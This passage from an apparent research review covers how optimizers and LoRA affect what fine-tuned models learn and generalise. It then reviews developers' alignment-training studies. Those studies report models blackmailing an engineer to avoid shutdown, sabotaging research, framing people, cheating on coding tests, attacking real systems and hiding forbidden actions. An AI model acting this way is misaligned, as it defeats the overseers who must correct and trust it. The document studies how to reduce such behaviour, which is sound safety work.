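- The results on the order of learning assume weights that start near zero. A pretrained model already has large weights, so gradient descent's early exponential race may hardly take place. LoRA's added matrix does start at zero, which brings it somewhat closer to the theory.
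- In the deep linear networks, each component explains a separate part of the targets. Disposition and phrasing explain the same responses, so learning one removes much of the gradient for the other.
- Real transformers are nonlinear. In Dragutinović and colleagues' own small transformer, SGD's advantage disappeared when they added layer normalisation, extra feed-forward layers or a cross-entropy loss, all of which language models normally use.
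- Most of the proofs replace Adam with sign descent, and Muon with an exact version that has no running average. Adam's averages make its steps depend on how often a gradient appears, which sign descent on the full dataset ignores.
- The margin theorems describe the limit of endless training, and the direction of the weights settles only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps grows. Three passes through 1,000 conversations in batches of 32 take about 94 steps.
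- Strength is a property of the data as the model represents them, so nobody can read it off the text of the examples. A researcher would have to measure how strongly the disposition and the phrasing each appear in the pretrained model's activity before the theorems could predict which one a given optimizer favours.

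## Training runs that compare optimizers

Researchers can also study an optimizer's bias empirically, by training the same network on the same data with several optimizers and testing what each trained network has learned. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly to compare Muon with AdamW. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the groups measured different things.

### Half-shuffled text

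Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tried to separate learning patterns from learning by rote. They cut 40 million tokens of web text into blocks of 1,024 and shuffled the tokens within about half of the blocks. A shuffled block keeps its words but loses its grammar and meaning, so a model can complete it only by memorising it. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (about 123 million parameters) on the mixture with each optimizer.

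To test a model, they gave it 128 tokens from its own training data and checked whether its continuation matched the original exactly.

| Measure | Muon | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, 1 token (%) | 88.9 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| Clean text, 8 tokens (%) | 44.8 | 49.8 | 60.3 |
| Clean text, 16 tokens (%) | 25.4 | 29.7 | 40.8 |
| Shuffled text, 1 token (%) | 65.0 | 55.8 | 32.9 |
| Shuffled text, 8 tokens (%) | 12.2 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
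| Shuffled text, 16 tokens (%) | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Final training loss | 1.143 | 1.440 | 2.310 |

The Muon model recalled more shuffled text and less clean text than any other model, and the SGD model did the opposite. Under every optimizer, the model learned clean text first, but with Muon its recall of shuffled text began to rise much earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude that with Muon, the model starts memorising by rote before it has fully learned the patterns. They suggest this happens because a Muon step changes a weight matrix in nearly all directions at once, which lets the model store more unrelated items.

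This is hard to judge because the three models had not fitted the data equally well. The SGD model's final loss was twice the Muon model's, and most of the difference probably comes from shuffled blocks that the SGD model had not yet memorised. It might have memorised them with longer training. Memorising the shuffled half may also use up capacity that the clean half needs, which could explain why the SGD model did best on clean text even though it learned more slowly. If so, its lead would shrink as its loss fell. Comparing the models at the point where each recalls clean text equally well would show whether Muon makes memorisation happen earlier relative to learning clean text or speeds up all learning.

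Recall of clean text is also a doubtful measure of pattern learning. A model of this size can't predict 90% of the tokens in web text it has never seen, so a score that high must come largely from memorisation, even if patterns made the text easier to memorise. Testing the model on clean text kept out of the training data would have measured pattern learning more directly.

Two other details limit the comparison. Liu and colleagues tried four learning rates and kept the run with the best clean accuracy for each optimizer, so the shuffled scores might differ at another rate. Their version of SGD also rescales every layer's step to a set size, unlike plain SGD.

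Memorising shuffled blocks also differs from memorising a stock phrase. The shuffled half contains thousands of unrelated sequences, whereas in the invented example the model trains on nearly the same admission 1,000 times, which makes that sentence one of the strongest patterns in the data. An optimizer that is good at storing many rare items is not necessarily the one that ties a behaviour to a single repeated sentence.

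### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues studied a case closer to the problem of repeated phrasing, in which a cue predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to every image, in a position that depended on the digit. The network could label every training image correctly using either the digit or the pixel. They tuned the learning rate for each optimizer, and used ordinary small batches and a cross-entropy loss.

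They then tested the networks on images without the pixel, and on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, such as a 4 with the pixel that had accompanied every 3. The SGD network relied on the digit for longer during training than the Muon network did. When the digit and pixel disagreed at the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. A run ten times as long did not change the SGD result.

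In both networks, a simple classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover either the digit or the pixel perfectly. The optimizer had therefore changed which feature determined the answer, even though the networks contained much the same information.

SGD did better than Muon at the pixel's original brightness, but Muon overtook it as the researchers made the pixel brighter. This fits the theory that gradient descent learns strong components first, since a bright enough pixel becomes the strong component. Adam could also do worse than SGD, so earlier claims that SGD's simplicity bias always makes spurious cues more harmful were too general.

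For accuracy on digits without the pixel, a small change to the data mattered more than the choice of optimizer. When only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, all three optimizers reached almost perfect accuracy on these digits. They still differed on images where the features conflicted, and SGD again did better with a dim pixel but worse with a bright one. This is a reason for a developer worried about one repeated question to add some examples without it before trying another optimizer.

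The comparison across brightness levels uses each network's peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. Finding that peak requires test images unlike the training data, and a developer who had such examples could train on some of them. It is also unclear which brightness level a repeated question would correspond to, since that depends on how strongly the language model represents the question internally.

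### Combinations missing from the training data

A model can also face familiar inputs and outputs in new combinations. Dragutinović and colleagues' routing experiment used a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all sharing one hidden layer. Each kind of input represents the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed target vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output.

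A network that translates every input into a common internal code can also handle the other 35 pairings. The network trained with SGD did this, but one trained with simplified Muon gave poor answers on unseen pairings. The SGD network's hidden layer used about four main directions, which is what the task needs, while the other network's used many more. Both networks fitted the training pairings perfectly, so the difference can't come from one having fitted its training data better, as it could in the result from shuffled text.

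They next trained a small transformer on sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. With a step of 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The training data contained steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. The transformer trained with SGD predicted the −2 sequence almost as well as the sequence for 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly, and Adam and AdamW did not solve the problem either. SGD again did well and Muon poorly when they left out a different step and when they used more attention heads.

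Neither stronger weight decay nor introducing the steps in stages helped with Muon's failure. AdamW did better when the researchers activated the weights one attention head at a time, although the result depended heavily on the learning rate. This supports the idea that the order in which parts of a network learn affects what they learn.

However, SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers added standard parts of a language model or made the attention heads smaller. In those variants SGD failed too. So although the experiment shows that an optimizer can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, it gives little reason to expect SGD to find one in an ordinary language model.

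### Better features from Muon pretraining

The evidence in Muon's favour comes mainly from pretraining. Ruan and colleagues pretrained image classifiers and GPT-2-style language models with different optimizers, then tested them on damaged inputs and new tasks. They trained the language models with only Adam and Muon because SGD trains such models poorly. They measured the language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 38 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 38 equally likely tokens.

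| Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged images, convolutional network: accuracy (%) | 28.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| Damaged images, vision transformer: accuracy (%) | 54.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 |
| Text with typing errors, GPT-2: perplexity (lower is better) | 39.7 | not tested | 37.9 |
| Alpaca instructions after fine-tuning, GPT-2: perplexity (lower is better) | 16.3 | not tested | 15.1 |

Muon also matched or beat the other optimizers when the researchers froze the image networks and trained a new classifier on top for flowers, food, cars or satellite pictures. The gains after fine-tuning GPT-2 are less certain. The standard deviations across seeds for Alpaca were 0.8 for Adam and 0.6 for Muon, so the ranges overlap. The larger language model showed the same pattern but had only one run per optimizer.

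The models had the same training budget but performed differently on clean text. On text with typing errors, the Muon model's loss is lower by about 0.05 per token. Liu and colleagues found a difference of 0.036 on clean text when they pretrained GPT-2 models with the two optimizers. The data differ, but the two differences in loss are similar in size, which suggests that Muon may mainly have produced a better language model, with little extra robustness. Fitting lines that relate performance on damaged text to performance on clean text, as in the studies of carry-over between topics, would help separate robustness from general improvement.

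Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned all their language models with Adam, including those they had pretrained with Muon. Their results therefore show that pretraining with Muon can produce a good starting point, but not what happens when a developer fine-tunes with Muon on a small dataset. Both findings could be right. During pretraining, a model usually sees most passages once or a few times, so memorising one helps little with the next. Small-scale fine-tuning repeats the same examples several times, so memorising them directly lowers the loss.

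Some of Liu and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, their Muon-pretrained GPT-2 had a loss of 3.200 on mathematics problems, and the AdamW-pretrained one 3.510. They then fine-tuned each model with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The Muon model kept a clear lead on following instructions and a slight one on code, but fell slightly behind on mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest that Muon is worse at learning reasoning from little data. But an initial advantage usually shrinks once both models have been fine-tuned on the task, so only the Muon model's small final deficit on mathematics needs a special explanation.

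The difference between pretraining and fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because the digit and routing networks also started from random weights, and Muon or its simplified form sometimes generalised worse there. The tests may matter more than the stage of training. Typing errors damage a familiar kind of input, while an unseen pairing requires a rule that the training data did not force the network to learn. A researcher could check this by keeping the number of steps fixed, varying how often each example is repeated, and giving every model both kinds of test. None of the studies described here did this.

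### Changing optimizers before fine-tuning

Most public models were pretrained with AdamW or a close relative. Fine-tuning one with Muon may change how the model learns, and Muon may also work poorly on weights that a different optimizer produced.

Qu and colleagues separated these effects by pretraining two models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, then fine-tuning both models on Wikipedia articles separately with each optimizer. The table shows perplexity on new articles as a share of its value before fine-tuning, averaged over three seeds at the best learning rate for each method.

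| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained model | Adam-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Full, with Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, with Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, with Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

In full fine-tuning, each model did best with the optimizer used to pretrain it. Testing only the Adam-pretrained model would therefore have made Adam look better for fine-tuning, and testing only the other would have made it look worse.

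The mismatch can also make a model lose more of its earlier abilities. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics, it solved 61.7% of test problems with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Its average score on five commonsense tests fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon. The Muon version also learned less mathematics, so greater learning does not explain its extra forgetting. On a broad set of instructions, the two optimizers gave almost identical scores.

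Liu and colleagues compared forgetting more thoroughly. They fine-tuned their GPT-2 models at several learning rates, saved copies during training, and measured each copy's loss on the new task and on pretraining text. For each method, they kept the copies that no other copy from that method beat on both measures. On all three datasets, the pretraining optimizer, whether AdamW or Muon, gave the best combinations of learning and forgetting. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well, but the model forgot considerably more at the same task loss.

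Their explanation starts from how much fine-tuning changes a layer's output on old text. If ΔW is the change in the layer's weights and x is its input when the model reads pretraining text, then approximately

$$\text{forgetting} \propto \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert_2^2$$

The 𝔼 denotes an average over the text. Suppose x has 100 entries and a length of 1. If the entries are all equal, each is 0.1 and they add up to 10. If x is sparse, with a single non-zero entry, they add up to 1. An Adam-like step that moves every weight by η can change each output by up to 10η in the first case but only η in the second. Liu and colleagues found that AdamW pretraining gives sparser inputs than Muon pretraining, so AdamW fine-tuning should do less damage to a model pretrained with AdamW. The limit on how much a Muon step can change the outputs depends on the length of x and not on how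 sparse it is, so sparser inputs do not lower that limit. The formula applies to each layer separately and assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. It therefore makes the effect plausible but does not show how large it should be in a big model.

#### Evidence against a lasting cost

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, question whether a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers matters for final performance. They pretrained seven models with 1.2 billion parameters each, choosing randomly between AdamW and Muon at each step. The probability of choosing Muon ranged from 0 to 1 across the models. They then fine-tuned each model with the same seven optimizer mixtures on a broad collection of tasks, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks over three fine-tuning seeds.

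They split each score into four parts:

$$X_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α_i is the effect of pretraining mixture i, and β_j is the effect of fine-tuning mixture j. The remainder γ_ij is how much better or worse a pair does than those separate effects predict. If matching helped, γ would be clearly positive for matching pairs. It was −0.2 points for AdamW followed by AdamW, +0.2 for Muon followed by Muon, and between −0.6 and +0.3 for the other matching pairs. These values are about as large as the variation between seeds. More Muon steps in fine-tuning generally raised the score, whichever optimizer was used for pretraining.

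The result is less clear for longer pretraining, which they tested only with pure AdamW and pure Muon.

| Pretraining | Average score after AdamW fine-tuning (%) | After Muon fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

Applying the formula to the first two rows alone gives a mean of 17.2. Muon pretraining adds 0.7 and Muon fine-tuning adds 0.8, which predicts 18.7 for the all-Muon model, 0.1 below its actual score. For the last two rows, the prediction is 26.85 and the actual score is 27.6, a remainder of 0.75. Variation between seeds probably doesn't explain a remainder that large, although the seeds cover only the fine-tuning stage. In those rows, Muon fine-tuning raised the Muon-pretrained model's score by 2.9 points but didn't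 help the AdamW-pretrained model. Using the same optimizer for both stages may therefore matter more after long pretraining than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

Tests on public models support that conclusion better. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned six models from the Llama and Qwen families, all pretrained with AdamW and with up to 14 billion parameters. Muon gave the higher average score on five of them. The differences were below one point for every Qwen model and three points for Llama 2-7B.

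Page, Joshi and Sonawane (2025), in *MuonAll*, also found similar benchmark scores for the two optimizers in models with up to half a billion parameters. Their evidence is weaker because they used only one learning-rate setting per optimizer for each model. For one of the three models, AdamW's validation loss was 0.00003, compared with 0.53 for Muon. No model could predict ordinary new text that well, so something almost certainly went wrong in that run.

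In Qu and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2-7B scored about four points lower on a mathematics test when trained with Muon than with Adam, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiment it scored about two points higher on the same test with Muon than with AdamW. Qu and colleagues trained it on 100,000 mathematics examples, and Zhao and colleagues used a broad mixture of tasks. The number of passes and other settings also differed, but the training data may well explain the reversal. If so, Qu and colleagues' result is more relevant to a developer who trains on one narrow behaviour.

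### Learning rate and LoRA

An apparent difference between optimizers can come from a poor choice of learning rate. When Zhao and colleagues continued training on pretraining data with the same learning rate for every mixture, models did better if the optimizer stayed the same, but that advantage disappeared when they used the best rate for each mixture.

Forgetting seems harder to remove by tuning the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues also found that matching the optimizer reduced forgetting during fine-tuning, but they only tested one learning rate. Liu and colleagues swept the learning rate and still found less forgetting at equal task performance. In Qu and colleagues' sweep, a mismatch lowered the best learning rate and worsened the best perplexity, so lowering the learning rate only partly made up for the mismatch.

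Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that lowering the learning rate, without changing the optimizer, greatly reduced the loss of general ability while keeping similar performance on the target task. No method they tried entirely removed the trade-off between the two. A study that compares optimizers at one learning rate each may therefore mostly measure the effect of update size.

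The learning rate also explains much of the disagreement over LoRA. In the table above, LoRA reduced the penalty from a mismatch by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and by 78% for the Adam-pretrained one. In full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B on mathematics and code, Muon turned the weights five to seven times as far from their original direction as Adam did, but with LoRA it turned them less than Adam did. Qu and colleagues conclude that LoRA helps by limiting how far the weights can move. Consistent with this, Muon's mathematics scores got worse at high LoRA ranks, where LoRA behaves more like full fine-tuning.

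Liu and colleagues report that full fine-tuning with the original optimizer beats LoRA. For every copy of GPT-2 trained with LoRA, they found a fully fine-tuned copy that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. But that copy was often trained at a lower learning rate than the best one for the task. When they compared the methods only at their best rates, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, as is usual. Qu and colleagues also compared the methods at their best rates, so the two studies are compatible. LoRA can reduce the harm from an unsuitable optimizer even if full fine-tuning is the better choice when the original optimizer is available.

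Many experiments on emergent misalignment used LoRA. If LoRA makes Adam and Muon behave more alike, comparing them only with LoRA could miss a difference that would appear in full fine-tuning.

### Recall, prediction and ability

The studies use at least five kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | What a better result shows |
|---|---|
| Exact continuation of training passages | The model can reproduce text it has seen |
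| Loss or perplexity on new text | The model gives that text a higher probability |
| Labels for digits without the pixel, or with the wrong one | The network relies on the shape of the digit |
| Predictions for unseen pairings or steps | The network has learned a rule that covers them |
| Benchmark scores | The model solves more problems |

As with the puzzle experiments, none of these is a disposition, because a model can have an ability without tending to use it. The experiment on digits with a misleading pixel comes closest, because the network could use either feature and the test showed which one it used. But digit labels have a right answer, and the network had no earlier habits for training to overcome.

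Forgetting scores are especially easy to misread. Developers normally want little forgetting, but a general disposition has to change what the model does outside the training topic. Soligo and colleagues found that the broadly misaligned solution altered predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. An optimizer that barely changes those predictions might therefore preserve the model's abilities but also keep the new behaviour narrow. That may or may not be what the developer wants, and a forgetting score alone isn't enough to tell whether the behaviour has spread.

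### A fair test

The developer in the invented example could test the question directly by using AdamW to train some models to admit errors and Muon to train others. Whether the result was informative would depend on several choices.

The first is the starting model. If it was pretrained with AdamW, switching to Muon for fine-tuning could affect the results for reasons unrelated to dispositions. Repeating the comparison on a Muon-pretrained model would show whether this happens, and the formula Zhao and colleagues used would separate the effect of the fine-tuning optimizer from the effect of matching it to the pretraining optimizer. The two starting models should admit errors at similar rates before fine-tuning.

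The developer also has to specify the optimizers exactly, including which weights AdamW trains in a Muon run and whether SGD rescales each layer's step. Batch size, training data and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning should stay the same across optimizers.

To match in-domain learning, the developer can save copies of the model during each optimizer's learning-rate sweep and compare those that admit the same share of errors in new Python conversations, for instance 85%. Choosing each optimizer's copy with the best results on new topics instead would favour whichever optimizer had produced more copies.

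The training data should come in two versions, one with a single fixed question and one with many wordings. The theory and the digit experiment suggest that an optimizer's effect depends on how strong and how constant a cue is, so one dataset isn't enough for a general answer. Both versions should include conversations in which the assistant was right. The tests should also vary wording and topic separately, for reasons the invented results below illustrate. In these results, all four models admit 85% of errors on the kind of prompt used in training.

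| Training questions | Optimizer | Python, new wording (%) | New topic, familiar wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed question | AdamW | 60 | 45 |
| One fixed question | Muon | 48 | 44 |
| Many wordings | AdamW | 82 | 47 |
| Many wordings | Muon | 81 | 46 |

In this example, Muon ties the behaviour more closely to the fixed question, and varied wording removes the difference. The optimizer has almost no effect on whether admissions carry over to history or budgets. A single "out-of-domain" score that mixed tests of new wording with tests of new topics would hide this. Further tests should cover prompts that combine a new topic with new wording, system prompts that discourage admissions, and cases in which the assistant was right. They must also check general ability, because a model that has become worse at finding errors will admit fewer of them even if it is just as willing to admit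 them.

The number of seeds determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose the rate on new wording varies between runs with a standard deviation of six points. With three runs per optimizer, the margin of error for the difference is about 14 points, so the 12-point gap in the table could be due to chance. With six runs each, the margin falls to about 8 points. Trying five learning rates for each of the four combinations takes 20 runs, and six seeds at the chosen rates take another 24. Adding the Muon-pretrained starting model doubles the total to 88 runs, each on only one or two thousand short conversations.

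## Evidence from developers' own alignment training

AI developers face the same problem with the models they release, since they can write examples of good conduct for only a tiny share of the situations a model will encounter. SFT seems to matter a great deal for Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. Both versions of each model scored similarly on tests of misalignment, refusals and reward hacking, so later training apparently changed these properties little. Google DeepMind does not extend this finding to other model families.

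### Training on dilemmas and on advice

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. The main test averages results across three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

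| Data for further fine-tuning | Approximate size (tokens) | Harmful choices in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless responses | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, responses with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3 |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1 |

The small improvement to 15% is surprising, because all of the roughly 10,000 training transcripts show the assistant declining a harmful option very similar to those in the test. To get better responses, the researchers gave Claude instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules when it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant's choices were harmless in both datasets, but the new responses more often discussed the ethics of the choice.

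Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Another explanation is that Claude had written the plain responses without extra instructions, so it already gave them a fairly high probability and training had little left to change. This fits with the finding that putting a system prompt that urges ruthlessness before the good responses during training reduced misalignment further. The technique is the reverse of inoculation prompting, since the prompt makes good behaviour more surprising.

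In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. The examples are ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model acts on its own with software tools. The improvement came partly from the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

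### Why the separate audit matters

The model trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the test and the model trained on advice both choose the harmful option in about 1% of the test dilemmas, so the results don't distinguish them. Because the first model was trained on dilemmas like these, only a different kind of test can show whether it became more ethical in general or only learned to respond well to this kind of prompt.

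Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, was such a test. The advice-trained model had the best overall score on it, while training on dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour outside the kind of situation the dilemmas covered. Worse, the dilemmas no longer revealed the problem, so a developer who looked only at them would have thought it solved.

The comparison is good evidence that the advice taught something broader, but it does not isolate the cause, because the advice answers had gone through the rewriting step and the dilemma responses had not. If the audit's situations are also more similar to the advice than to the dilemmas, that similarity would explain part of the result. Rewriting the dilemma responses in the same way would help to identify the cause.

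Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison adds only modest support.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, then on a small amount of general chat data. None of this material showed Claude handling the test dilemmas. A large collection of documents with an emphasis on stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures and the 22% above come from different set-ups, so they do not show that documents work less well than advice.

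The researchers found that models which recalled the constitution's contents better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. This is some evidence against the possibility that a model learns to recite the constitution without acting on it. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately.

Other results suggest that the good behaviour remains partly tied to the Claude character. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about values differently depending on whether they were about what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think.

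Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the documents persisted through RL in smaller Claude models. In a separate RL experiment, they left the users' requests unchanged but varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the dilemmas improved slightly but significantly faster, which also suggests that diverse prompts help.

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, so how they generalised from the fine-tuning examples depended partly on what they had learned beforehand.

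### A less hopeful assessment

Anthropic's researchers give different impressions of how well such training works. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's reasons for the team's new priorities include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently did not prevent all such behaviour.

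The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey's remark describes what often happens across many efforts and *Teaching Claude Why* highlights the ones that worked. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempts also generalised poorly, and they reached the advice dataset only after trying many variants.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to mitigate ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. A similar caution applies here because these results are for the best methods. They show that good generalisation is achievable, but provide little evidence of how often a first attempt would achieve it.

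### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI tested generalisation with RL instead of SFT. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations that each call for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of twelve domains. In one example, which resembles the invented case of the faulty Python functions, a user cannot find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and the scoring criteria reward a clear retraction.

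These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The researchers trained a baseline model on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computation. They also ran three variants to find out where any improvement came from.

| The 5% of special data | Tests | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All traits and domains | 53 independent evaluations | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average over all 53 |
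| Health conversations only | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
| No health or science conversations | 10 health and mental-health evaluations | Similar gains to the full dataset |
| All traits and domains, but rewards for general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant improvement |

The health-only run is the strongest evidence of transfer between topics. For example, on a programming test that tempts the model to cheat, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. But the gain of 3.7 points on questions adapted from the original emergent-misalignment work was not statistically significant.

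The run with the changed reward used the same prompts as the full run, so the improvement must have come from which responses earned a reward, and exposure to conversations about ethics or medicine was not enough to produce it.

Refusals explain some of the improvement. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusing is often the safe response there. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic. The improvement in deployment will probably be less than the headline figure.

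Jagadeesh and colleagues relate their results to the idea that alignment tests reflect shared underlying traits. Across OpenAI models, scores on different tests were weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. One shared component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15–21% expected by chance. These results fit several partly related tendencies better than a single disposition to behave well.

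#### What reinforcement learning can show about SFT

RL gives the model no target text, so copied phrasing cannot explain why health training reduced cheating at programming, although the scoring may favour a certain style. The experiment shows that rewarding good behaviour in one domain can produce a broader tendency. It cannot show that SFT on ideal answers to the same health questions would have the same effect, because those answers would give the model wording to copy.

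Kutasov and colleagues report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the prompts from their SFT experiments had similar effects in RL with suitable rewards, which partly links the two methods. A direct test would train one copy of a model with RL, train another with SFT on the first copy's best responses, and compare the two on tests outside health.

In OpenAI's other result, which bears more directly on narrow fine-tuning, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice. One had been through the beneficial RL and the other had had no RL. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, their scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. On a general test of misalignment, the score of the model with beneficial RL fell by only 0.08, and the other's by 0.36. The harm from the medical training therefore spread much less to other behaviour in the model with beneficial RL. Since the comparison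 model had no RL, the protection may come from extensive RL in general rather than from rewarding beneficial traits.

### How the goblins spread

Developers also see the effects of narrow training spread when they do not intend it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The main source was an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, one reward used to train that personality scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

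Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere, which looks like context-bound behaviour. Yet during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. These findings are compatible. If, for example, the rate tripled from 4% to 12% with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.15% without it, the habit would have spread everywhere while remaining concentrated in one context.

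OpenAI attributes the wider habit to transfer from the Nerdy training, which the Persona Hierarchy Model would predict for a persona close to the default assistant. A second route ran through SFT, where developers reuse model-written responses as training examples, so answers that mention goblins could teach later models to mention them more. OpenAI found many such examples in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI reports no controlled run that separates the two routes, so their relative importance is unknown.

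The case also complicates the contrast between dispositions and wording, because a word spread across topics and system prompts, much as Sadasivan's small models repeated phrases of self-criticism on new problems.

### Deleting examples and replacing them

After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) reports that such filtering often works less well than developers expect. The researchers studied blackmail in a version of Anthropic's test, expressions of distress after repeated criticism, and "date confusion", in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026.

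In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, changing only the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model showed both blackmail and date confusion. With Olmo's original training responses, which came from two other models, it did not, nor did it with responses from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The two traits therefore came largely from the responses.

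The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered. For blackmail, these were 540 prompts for which the response from Gemini or in Olmo's data was role-play.

| Responses to the 540 role-play prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Does the trained model blackmail? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |

Date confusion followed the same pattern with 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date. Deleting the relevant examples had almost no effect, while replacing the responses removed the trait. This is probably because deletion leaves the model's behaviour in role-play unspecified, so the remaining Gemini responses determine it, whereas replacement gives the model examples of different behaviour. Rewriting the affected answers might therefore work better than deleting them for a developer with unwanted goblins,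 though neither company reports testing this.

Google DeepMind considers seven explanations for why filtering failed. The experiments count against two that attribute the failure to the prompts, because blackmail and date confusion persisted when Olmo's prompts were paired with Gemini's responses. They also count against the explanation that pretraining had fixed these traits, since training the same pretrained model on other responses removed them. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the responses, so the prompts may matter more for that trait.

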